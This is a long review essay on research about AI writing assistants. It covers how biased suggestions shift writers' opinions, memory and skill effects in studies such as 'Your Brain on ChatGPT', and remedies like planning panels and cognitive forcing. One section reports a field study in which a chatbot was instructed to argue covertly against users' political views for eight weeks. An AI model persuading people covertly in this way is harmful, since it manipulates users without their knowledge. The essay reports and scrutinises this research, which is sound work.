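People who accepted no suggestions but changed their opinions weren't complacent in the strict sense, because they put no unchecked AI text into their essays. They must also have read at least some of the suggestions to be persuaded by them. These writers would show no over-reliance on the usual measures, such as the share of AI text or the number of planted errors in the final draft.

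One could object that they were complacent about what they came to believe. People who believe a suggested statistic without looking it up have checked the AI's output too little, even if they never use it in their text. That objection is fair when the claim is false or doubtful, but less convincing for true arguments, which would pass any check of the suggestion itself. To discover what the suggestion left out, the writer would have to look for the other side's case, and few people do that before rejecting a sentence.

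The result for people who refused every suggestion also has a statistical weakness. Researchers randomly assigned the assistant, but writers chose whether to accept its text, so those who refused may differ from the average person in the group that wrote alone. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If the same was true in 2026, the refusers should have started further from the AI's position, so it is more striking that they ended up closer to it. But confident writers and fast typists may also have refused more often, and it is unclear which way that would shift the result.

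### Dissonance, self-perception or memory

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mental process behind the shift, and named three candidates. In *cognitive dissonance*, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust their opinion to match. In *self-perception*, they have no firm opinion and infer one from what they wrote, as they might infer another person's opinion from that person's essay. In *biased scanning*, writing makes one side's arguments easier to recall, so people think of those arguments when they answer the survey.

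Dissonance should affect people most when they have argued against a firm belief. It is usually stronger when they feel they chose freely to do so, and writers with an assistant mostly felt in control. Self-perception should most affect people who had no firm belief beforehand. An experiment that first measured the direction and strength of people's opinions could help distinguish the two effects.

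Complacency and lost ownership don't easily explain why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted their views, unless the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words. That is quite possible, because reactive writers take up suggested topics without copying the sentences. Biased scanning can explain the shift more easily, since a rejected argument still comes to mind, but it is hard to distinguish from informational influence. A suggestion that reminded someone of a fact she already knew may have changed how she weighed the question without teaching her anything new.

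To separate these explanations, a study could ask people to list the best arguments on both sides just before the survey. A shift in opinion that came only from what was on their minds should then shrink, while one based on new facts should survive better. A study could also have some people type out the suggested sentences and others only read them, with the same sentences appearing at the same moments. Any extra shift among the typists would be good evidence of behavioural influence.

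### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these writing experiments measured opinions soon after people had finished. They also had people write about a political question with one-sided suggestions at nearly every pause, which most people don't do in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people in conditions closer to ordinary life. For eight weeks, some used a custom-built chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used the same chatbot without this instruction, and some of those had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

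The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because users don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

The gap makes sense if persuasion depends mainly on how much relevant information people take in. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely mention economic policy, so eight weeks of use could contain less argument than ten minutes of open debate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models beat skilled human persuaders largely by presenting more information more quickly. After coaching, the humans could match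 an AI restricted to human speed and message length.

The result is a good reason to doubt that the half-point shift from autocomplete would grow with each week of use. It also counts against the idea that covert persuasion is especially powerful, since the open attempt worked far better. However, the field experiment is weaker evidence about writing than about chatbots. People who asked the chatbot questions weren't usually composing their own case for or against the policy, so behavioural influence had little chance to occur. Someone drafting a letter to a newspaper about fracking has already chosen to spend half an hour on the subject, and a biased assistant would offer suggestions at every pause.

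Finding out would take a longer experiment, in which people use a writing assistant with a slant on one issue for their normal emails and documents for two months, then give their opinions. The issue might come up so rarely that the effect is tiny. It could still matter for people who write about one subject all the time, such as a press officer or a councillor's assistant.

### Disowning the words and keeping the opinion

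Whether writers feel that a text is their own depends largely on whether they recognise their own decisions in it, but they can believe what it says either way. People can be convinced by a newspaper editorial without imagining that they wrote it. Similarly, a writer may delete a suggestion because its phrasing seems stiff and unlike her own, yet still think it made a good point.

Weak ownership might offer some protection against behavioural influence. If the depot manager thinks of the paragraph about the vans as the AI's work, she has little reason to infer her own beliefs from it or to feel uncomfortable that it contradicts them. Weak ownership should offer no protection against informational influence, because a fact about a broken van is equally good evidence whoever typed it. Researchers could test this by telling some writers to regard the accepted text as their own and others to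 regard it as the AI's, then comparing how far each group's opinions moved.

Goals seem to work differently from beliefs. People who received goals written by GPT-5.2 felt less ownership of them and did less to pursue them, but pursuing a goal takes weeks of effort. Once a person has accepted the reasons for a belief, she can hold it without further effort, and she may soon forget where she found those reasons. The manager could delete the AI's paragraph, rewrite the whole report in her own words, and still tell head office on the phone that the vans were the problem.

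## What happens to writers when the AI is taken away?

If the AI is unavailable next quarter, the depot manager will have to write the complaints report herself. She may struggle because she thought little about the last one, or because she can't remember what it said. She may also have become a worse writer. That would be the most serious problem, since she could reread the old report in ten minutes but might need months to regain her skill.

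Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for relying on an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. This is often a good thing. It is harder to find out whether offloading also harms memory or skill, and the most famous experiment on writing provides much more evidence about memory than about skill.

### Essays under an EEG cap

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people, most of them students at universities around Boston, write essays in three sessions over four months. In each session, participants chose one of three questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and had 20 minutes to answer it. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), 18 could search the web without AI answers, and 18 had no tools.

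Everyone wore a 32-electrode electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which picks up tiny voltage changes from brain activity. The researchers estimated *connectivity* from these signals, or how strongly activity at one electrode seemed to drive activity at another. Depending on the frequency of the brain waves, connectivity was 34% to 48% lower in people using a search engine and up to 55% lower in people using ChatGPT than in people without tools.

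ChatGPT users very probably did less mental work, since by the third session they mostly copied and pasted its text with little editing. But brain connectivity is a poor measure of effort. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna cautions that higher connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can accompany deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Connectivity also rose when people who had written three essays alone used ChatGPT for a fourth.

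Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found further problems with the EEG analysis. Each frequency band has 1,024 pairs of electrodes to compare. Even if the groups didn't differ, about 51 of those comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests. Kosmyna's team reports a correction, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how the team chose which analyses to run or how consistently it applied the correction.

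They also calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even for the more usual 80% chance, it would need about 100.

### Quoting one's own essay

After each session, an interviewer asked people to quote a sentence from their essay without looking, and how much of the essay was theirs. These are the numbers out of 18 in each group:

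| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The gap of 0 to 16 in the first row is far too large to be chance, even with a small sample. By the second session, people knew the question was coming, and most ChatGPT users could answer it, so they could remember a sentence when they had a reason to. Session 1 is the better guide to what writers normally retain, because they don't usually expect a test.

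Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting a sentence is a good test of learning. ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to recall, and a person can forget the wording of an argument but still understand it. The interviewer also asked people to summarise their main points, which would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report how well they did. The critics also note that people with a search engine were as good at quoting their own writing as people with no tools. Outside help therefore doesn't harm memory in general, and who composes the sentences may matter more.

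The ownership figures are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which ranks ChatGPT users lowest. In the first session, fewer search users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their essays, although three ChatGPT users said none of their essay was their own. The counts for that session leave out three ChatGPT users and five search users. Because the interviewer asked how much of the essay came from the tool, people may have been estimating their share of the work instead of describing a sense of ownership.

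*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* nearly replicates the memory result, with code instead of essays. Students who used ChatGPT got better marks for their programs than those who didn't (89% against 69%), but did worse on a quiz about what they had just submitted (41% against 53%). Two days later the quiz scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with and didn't forget any faster. The people whose goals were written by GPT-5.2 also had poorer recall than those who wrote their own.

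### The session in which the groups swapped

Only the fourth session could show what happens when writers lose ChatGPT. Of the 18 people who came to this optional session, nine had used ChatGPT before and now wrote alone, and the other nine switched from writing alone to using ChatGPT. Each wrote on a topic they had chosen in an earlier session.

The paper contradicts itself about which group remembered their essays better. In the results section, seven of the nine people now writing alone could quote their essay correctly, compared with one of the nine now using ChatGPT. The discussion gives the same numbers for the opposite groups, a reversal that Stanković and colleagues point out.

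The results and discussion sections differ on what people who stopped using ChatGPT could remember. According to the results section, they remembered their own writing perfectly well and had poor memory only of essays they had written with ChatGPT. The discussion says that three sessions with ChatGPT left them unable to remember even sentences they had just composed. The results section's account fits the earlier sessions better, but only the interview records could show which is right. Time reported the more alarming version, that the former ChatGPT users "remembered little of their own essays".

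The result for topic memory is easier to interpret. All nine people from the no-tools group recognised the three topics they had written about, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. Even with so few people, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that people remembered the ChatGPT essays less well weeks later.

When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in its first session, but lower than that group's later peaks. Kosmyna and colleagues see this as a sign of *cognitive debt*, in which saving effort now weakens independent thinking later. But the no-tools group had already practised writing alone in these conditions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Missing some practice might well produce the same pattern without any loss of ability.

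The topics were also familiar to the writers, and Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting may draw on different mental resources from writing something new. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that returns to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Without this group, researchers can't separate the effect of giving up ChatGPT from the effect of repeating an essay.

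Essay quality is the most direct test of unaided writing, and teachers and an AI judge both gave the former ChatGPT users high scores, although the teachers marked essays on two topics low for uniqueness. Kosmyna's team also found these writers reusing phrases that the ChatGPT group had favoured, such as "before speaking" and "perfect society". But two of the SAT questions were whether we should think before we speak and whether a perfect society is possible, so people could easily have taken the phrases from the questions.

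### A preliminary study becomes proof

Chow reported in Time that Kosmyna released the paper before peer review because she felt it was important to raise concerns. Within days, according to Make Tech Easier, headlines said the study had proved ChatGPT "makes you stupid". The researchers published an FAQ asking journalists not to use words such as "dumb" and "brain rot".

The headlines went well beyond *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, but the paper's abstract encouraged some of the alarm. It referred to "a likely decrease in learning skills" and described ChatGPT users as doing worse at every level, including scoring. The researchers later softened the wording on the paper's website to a need to "explore further any potential changes in learning skills". The website also tells readers to treat all the conclusions as preliminary.

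Images of brain activity probably made the study more persuasive than its evidence justified. Learning and the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap* complains that even professional sceptics promoted it as conclusive because it combined neuroscience with something they already believed. Gold recounts in *A Masterclass in Scientific Skepticism* that the neuroscientist Ashley Juavinett and the psychologist Cat Hicks were more doubtful, criticising both the brain maps and the lack of peer review in a podcast that June.

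### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied 1,222 people in three randomised experiments. In each, some people worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and get one. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning, and these people had to do three more problems alone. The others worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and pay didn't depend on getting them right.

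Two of the experiments used fractions, and the other used reading comprehension questions from SAT practice material. These are the results for the last three problems:

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

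The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with GPT-5. People who were weak at math could stay in the AI group by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI and based exclusions on that test. The gap shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

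How people used GPT-5 seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But people chose how to use GPT-5, and someone who wants to finish quickly may both ask for answers and skip problems later.

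Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who rely on them don't find out what they can do alone. Both are plausible, but so are less worrying explanations. People without AI had just practised on similar problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People with GPT-5 had just lost a very useful tool and may have been annoyed. In the later experiments the other group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen or general advice on taking tests.

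Another group could spend the ten minutes watching a video, with neither AI nor practice. If this group did as badly as the GPT-5 group, missed practice would be enough to explain the result.

The experiments used fractions and reading questions, not writing tasks. A writer who loses her AI might also give up sooner, perhaps by settling for the first acceptable sentence, but that is an inference. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

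### Habits of thought among 299 students

Short experiments can't show what years of daily use do. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their routine use of tools such as ChatGPT. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported reflecting less, feeling less need to understand the material and thinking less critically in their coursework. Students who liked technology, took risks and felt confident with computers were more prone to this, and previous experience with AI didn't make students less prone to it.

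Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which routine use weakens students' intellectual habits, which then leads them to rely on AI even more. Their statistical model assumes that trust increases use and that use reduces engagement. Suppose that trust and use have a correlation of 0.5, and use and engagement have one of −0.4 (both numbers are invented). If influence runs only along that chain, the correlation between trust and engagement should be

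0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2

The predicted correlation is still −0.2 if the chain is reversed, so that students who dislike hard thinking use AI more, and using it leads them to trust it. A model of this kind can therefore fit the survey very well without showing which way the influence runs. A heavy workload could also push students both to use AI and to think less about each assignment.

The survey also relies on self-reports, and students can think critically without reporting it or report it without doing it. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that the heaviest users are generally the most engaged students. To find out whether AI made them less engaged, researchers would have to follow students from before they started using it, or randomly assign some to go without.

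### Losing a skill or never learning it

Many experiments cited as evidence of lost skill tested people who were still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted use of GPT-4 did worse afterwards than students who had practised without it, though a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those who did not. The review concludes that such results "do not by themselves establish durable skill loss".

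The effects can be serious when students rely on AI before they have learned a skill. Choudhuri and colleagues describe an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test weeks later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on mathematical word problems in supervised tests, even as their unsupervised scores seemed to improve. A student who never learns to build an argument is no better off than one who forgets how, but the two need different remedies. Neither is in the same position as a professional who has written reports unaided for twenty years.

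The closest evidence of an existing skill declining comes from medicine. Doctors at several centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those afterwards. The drop is worrying, but nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed over the same period.

In some experiments, using AI did no harm or even helped. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people diagnosed the cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Less educated people who had used AI did modestly better than those who hadn't, and more educated people did no worse. The questions were about the content of the task, so AI help doesn't always leave people knowing less about their own work. As in Liu's experiments, the test came immediately afterwards.

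People may misjudge how much they have learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board game in which players with AI help did much better than others while they had it, but showed no reliable advantage afterwards. They still rated their unassisted play as more successful than the other players rated theirs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results on logic puzzles with AI were also a misleadingly high estimate of how well they would do without it. A writer who gets good marks for AI-assisted essays could easily overestimate how well they write alone.

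### Unaided writing

There is good evidence that people put in less effort when AI does much of the composing, and that they remember the text less well. Lasting loss of writing skill is unproven. The nine people who stopped using ChatGPT in the fourth session of Kosmyna's study wrote essays that teachers rated highly, but nine people are too few to establish that using it is either harmful or safe.

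Other writing experiments also leave open how well people write once AI is taken away. Kosmyna and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT improved students' essay scores but made no significant difference to what they learned or could apply elsewhere. They cite another, by Niloy and colleagues, as showing that ChatGPT 3.5 reduced students' creative writing ability, but those students were using ChatGPT during the final test, so the result doesn't show what they could do without it.

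*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) tested students after removing their AI support. The type of AI agent they had used made no significant difference to their unaided work. Students who knew more about generative AI did somewhat better, and those who had written well with AI generally wrote well without it. The study can't establish whether this last group had learned to write better or had been better writers all along.

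Studies of later work don't always take away the AI. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), the second writing task removed the planning aids that some participants had used in the first, but everyone could still use the chatbot. In Yin's experiment, professionals went back to writing without AI, and those who had previously pasted in AI text were less satisfied with writing this way. That could discourage them from writing alone even if they were as good at it as before.

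AI could also improve a person's unaided writing. A student who reads a clear opening paragraph from a model may learn how to write one, as she might from a good textbook, if she reads closely enough to notice why it works. If she accepts the paragraph after reading only the first few words, she doesn't learn from the example or practice writing one herself.

A convincing trial would randomly assign people to write with or without AI for several weeks, then have both groups write alone on a new topic at least a week after the AI group last used it. Graders who didn't know which group each writer was in would compare these pieces with samples from before the trial. A third group that did no writing during those weeks would show whether the AI users had got worse or had only improved less than people who practised alone.

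## Which forms of AI help keep writers attentive and attached to their text?

People who write without AI keep their sense of ownership and get practice, but they give up the time AI can save and the quality it can add. Researchers have therefore tried to change how AI helps instead of removing it. Some designs make suggestions sound like the writer, some get people to say more before the AI writes anything, and others interrupt people who are about to accept its text.

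Three measures matter for any of these remedies: whether people check the AI's text better, whether they feel more ownership of the result, and how much time or quality is lost. A remedy can do well on one and badly on another. If the housing officer's software learned to write closing paragraphs in exactly her style, she might feel that every letter was hers and still send a tenant the wrong due date.

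### Suggestions in the writer's own style

In *Who Owns the Text?* (January 2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon had 176 people each write three business texts of at least 200 words. Participants wrote an email proposing a software partnership without AI help. For a proposal about a new product feature, they could click "Ask AI" for a suggested next sentence. For a cover letter, they could click "Ask Emma", who was presented as a style and tone coach. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of suggestion, which were under 20 words and stayed grey until the writer accepted them.

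Half of the participants first supplied a sample of their own writing. GPT-4o listed five features of each sample's style, and the software added that list to the instructions for generating each suggestion.

People felt less ownership of both AI-assisted texts than of the email, by 1.03 points on a 1-to-7 scale for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. Presenting the AI as a coach therefore didn't prevent the loss. Both tasks felt less demanding than the email, by about 0.9 points out of 7. Quality was similar, although the proposals scored 0.28 points lower than the emails, a small but statistically significant difference. People were also more satisfied with the AI-assisted texts, whereas satisfaction fell in Dhillon and colleagues' earlier experiment with GPT-3.

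Matching the writer's style raised ownership by an average of 0.43 points, which is 42% of the loss on the proposal and 51% of the loss on the cover letter. But that average covers all three texts, including the email, which had no suggestions to personalise. The gain was 0.86 points for the cover letter alone and 0.34 for the proposal, though the proposal's gain could be chance. Ownership of the cover letter was 1.23 points below ownership of the email among people who got Emma's ordinary suggestions, and 0.47 points below among those who got personalised ones.

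Zhang and colleagues paired each kind of help with a different task, so we can't tell from their experiment whether personalisation worked better because of Emma or because of the cover letter. A cover letter describes the writer, so a sentence in the wrong voice may be more jarring there than in a product proposal. People might also have felt less ownership of the proposal than of the email even if they had written both without AI.

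The comparison between personalised and ordinary suggestions is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. But only the personalised group provided a writing sample, and knowing that the AI had studied their style may have made its sentences feel more familiar. In the postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues, all participants believed the AI was personalised, and actual personalisation made no significant difference to their sense of ownership.

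Personalisation can also carry over a style that doesn't suit the new text. One person's writing sample was a short story about the joy of gardening, and the resulting cover letter described a software tool as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". The ordinary suggestions instead used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset".

A more serious problem is that people took more text from the AI when it was personalised to sound like them, which raised its share of the text by about five percentage points. This average includes the email, which contained no AI text, so the increase in the other two texts must have been about seven points. In a 250-word text, that is 18 words, or roughly one more accepted suggestion.

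Accepting one more suggestion isn't necessarily over-reliance, since the suggestion may have been good. But people in the social media study rejected some sentences for not sounding like their own writing, and personalisation removes that reason without making the sentences any truer. It could therefore strengthen writers' sense of ownership while making their checking worse. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in personalised and ordinary suggestions and comparing how many remain in the final text.

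Zhang and colleagues found that people made about half as many edits when they had AI, and concluded that these writers revised less. However, the count included insertions, so accepting a sentence instead of typing it lowers the count even if the writer revises just as much. The AI supplied about 30% of the text, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

The researchers also recommend giving suggestions only on request, keeping them short, and showing them in a different colour until the writer accepts them. The experiment didn't test these features, because everyone with AI had all three. The best evidence on length comes from Dhillon's earlier experiment, in which suggested sentences reduced writers' sense of ownership less than suggested paragraphs did, but also led to worse essays.

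### Getting more from the writer first

In their original experiments, Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of a story when they had written a longer prompt. Requiring 150 words would annoy people who wanted to write less, so in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* they tested ways to make short prompts inconvenient but still possible. People had to fill a gauge before submitting a prompt, either by writing 150 words or by writing fewer and holding down the submit button for up to a minute to fill the rest. In another version, they filled the rest by moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times.

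Twenty-nine people had GPT-4.5 Preview write stories using an ordinary chat window, the version with the button and the version with the slider. The median prompt was 15 words with the ordinary window, 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership ratings, in the same order, were 28, 41 and 48 out of 100. People also reported more effort and frustration with the button and slider, though the median ratings were no higher than 20 out of 100. In each of these two versions, 16 of the 29 people didn't lengthen their prompt after first trying to submit it.

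Everyone used the ordinary window first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Some of the extra sense of ownership may also have been undeserved. Ownership correlated more closely with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.50) than with the length of their prompt (0.28). One participant said that moving the slider "felt like work" and led to a slightly deeper connection with the story. But moving a slider, even 200 times, adds nothing to the plot, and a remedy that makes people feel like authors without giving them more say in the story is of doubtful value.

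In a second experiment, with 30 other people, GPT-3.5 Turbo also suggested questions, such as how the characters' relationship influences the story. With the button or slider, the median prompt grew to about 150 words. Ownership wasn't significantly higher than in the first experiment, but both groups were small. Median ownership with the button was 59, compared with 41 without the questions, so the questions could still increase ownership.

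*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, published by Microsoft researchers in October 2026, tested a more useful way to get people to think before the AI writes. In the study, 297 people wrote two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about a client's plans for hybrid work. For the first brief, about half had to fill in planning panels before getting a draft. They specified the message, the reader and what the reader should do, then chose an approach, a structure and issues to address. The others used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document.

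Writers took much longer on the first brief with the planning panels, averaging 27.84 minutes compared with 16.35 without them. The panels also improved the briefs slightly, by 0.09 points when GPT-5.4 scored each one from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as argument and feasibility. Nobody had the panels for the second brief, but writers who had used them on the first still scored 0.07 points higher and took about as long as the others (10.78 minutes against 10.62). They also gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work into more explicit parts, which may explain why the advantage persisted.

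Human raters saw a larger benefit from the panels than GPT-5.4 did. On 107 briefs that both scored, the benefit in the human ratings was 0.44 points for the first brief and 0.43 for the second. Formatting may explain part of the difference, because briefs written with the panels had more headings and only the human raters saw them. The researchers had removed headings and other formatting for GPT-5.4. Formatting is less likely to explain the largest gap, which was 1.2 points on whether the first brief's proposals were feasible.

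The second brief came straight after the first, so nobody knows whether the habit would last until the following week. If it did last, and briefs were better all year, that would justify spending eleven extra minutes on one brief. Many people also skipped the thinking as soon as they could. On the second brief, 40% pasted much of the assignment into the chat as their prompt, even though the five best briefs would each earn a £20 bonus.

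The researchers didn't measure ownership, so the panels could have either raised or lowered it. People who choose the message and the reader make more of the decisions that seem to produce ownership, but participants with the panels felt slightly less in control than the others and rated the AI as less helpful. They may have remembered their work better. Three days later, 65% could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, but only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

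The same paper describes earlier research in which people with enough time produced better work and remembered more of the material when they started without unrestricted access to AI. The timing of AI access may therefore matter as much as the panels. The depot manager could get some of the benefit for free by writing down what she thinks caused the late parcels before she opens the chat.

### Limiting the help

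Another approach is to limit how much writers can use AI. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), 24 students wrote an essay about whether universities should encourage students to study what interests them. Eight wrote without AI and eight had unlimited use of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other eight could send it only three prompts, and its replies gave general guidance in no more than 100 words.

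Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Grades were 88% to 89% in all three groups. The students who wrote alone finished fastest, in 22.5 minutes on average, while those with limited access took 27.8 minutes and those with unlimited access took 30.4.

The difference between five out of eight students and two out of eight is weak evidence. If limiting access made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time. The question also measured declared authorship more than psychological ownership. The other six students with unlimited access were unsure whether they would submit the essay, and may have worried about breaking university rules. None of them refused outright, while one student with limited access did.

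The limit of three prompts may not have mattered much, because students in that group used only 2.5 on average. The type of reply probably mattered more, since a student who gets general guidance still has to write the sentences, while one with unlimited access can ask for finished paragraphs.

Two other studies favour advice over finished text. In Yin's study, professionals largely kept their sense of ownership when they used AI to refine their own ideas. In Chen and Chan's, non-experts wrote more effective advertisements when a model only commented on their work. Neither study tested whether people check advice more carefully than a draft. Bad advice can still mislead writers, but when AI only gives advice, a false sentence can't enter the text unless the writer types it.

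### Making people stop and think

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people as they decide, so that they have to think before following a recommendation. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to rule out another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice, though not on a writing task. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

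Some people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the recommendation. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the first group agreed with it 64% of the time, and the others 48% of the time.

Obstacles that forced people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the advice immediately found it 8% of the time, and those who faced an obstacle found it 27% of the time.

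Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with an obstacle and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that people with an obstacle did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Whether an obstacle is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A doctor answering patients should reject a few good sentences to avoid one dangerous one, but someone drafting a party invitation has little reason to.

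Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to like and trust the system less when they were better at resisting its mistakes. They report that the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is true for choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. For finding the right ingredient alone, everyone else improved by a similar amount (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for people who enjoy effortful thinking).

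Two experiments have since tested cognitive forcing in writing tasks. In one, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people using an AI that set out a plan before drafting. One group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to answer what-if questions about changing a step, a third had to answer both kinds, and a fourth answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without making the work feel more demanding, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been no better, or even worse.

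In the depot manager's case, the AI might plan to use the vehicle repair log to explain why parcels were late. If she had to state the plan's assumptions, she might notice that it assumes the vans caused the delays and leaves out staffing. That would be more useful than checking each sentence about the vans, because they could all be true.

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, having to write down reasons also made students accept fewer flawed suggestions. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions, four of them flawed. One, for example, invented a theory and its references, and another recommended irrelevant data. On average, students accepted 1.6 flawed suggestions with written reasons and 2.6 without. They accepted sound suggestions about as often in both cases (86% of the time with written reasons and 81% without), so writing reasons didn't simply make them more suspicious of all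 suggestions.

The drawback of requiring writers to justify their use of AI is the extra writing. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require 50 to 75 words of justification for every AI output. Justifying eight suggestions would take 400 to 600 words, which could easily be longer than the text the suggestions were meant to improve. Many of the students' reasons were superficial even in a one-off exercise, and people who had to write them every day would probably soon reuse the same sentence or ask an AI to write it.

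### Planted errors and cheaper checks

Software could also plant errors in its suggestions to keep writers alert, as an optional setting in police-report software does. If one suggestion in 200 already contains an error and the software plants an error in one of every 20, the writer would meet an error about once every 18 suggestions, often enough to give them a reason to keep checking.

Planted errors can also show how well someone checks, which writers otherwise have to guess. If a writer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her chance of catching one, d, is about 0.6. If she also corrects r real errors, the number she has missed is roughly

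r × (1 − d) / d

so someone who corrected six real errors probably left four in the text. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The nonsensical sentence in a police report doesn't meet that condition, so it would make the officer look more careful than he is.

Only indirect evidence suggests that planting errors would make writers more careful. In the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed more faults when the routine's reliability kept changing. But the doctors in Biro's study missed most of the errors in their drafts, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Frequent errors alone evidently don't make people vigilant, so the software would probably also have to tell writers promptly which errors they had missed. It would also have to remove those errors, or a writer who caught 12 of 20 would send out the other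 eight.

General warnings are much less burdensome, but they failed to reduce the influence of biased autocomplete. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that people preferred specific wording such as "double-check for accuracy" to vague statements that AI makes mistakes, and that repeating the same notice with every prompt may be unhelpful. However, people may not act on a notice just because they like it.

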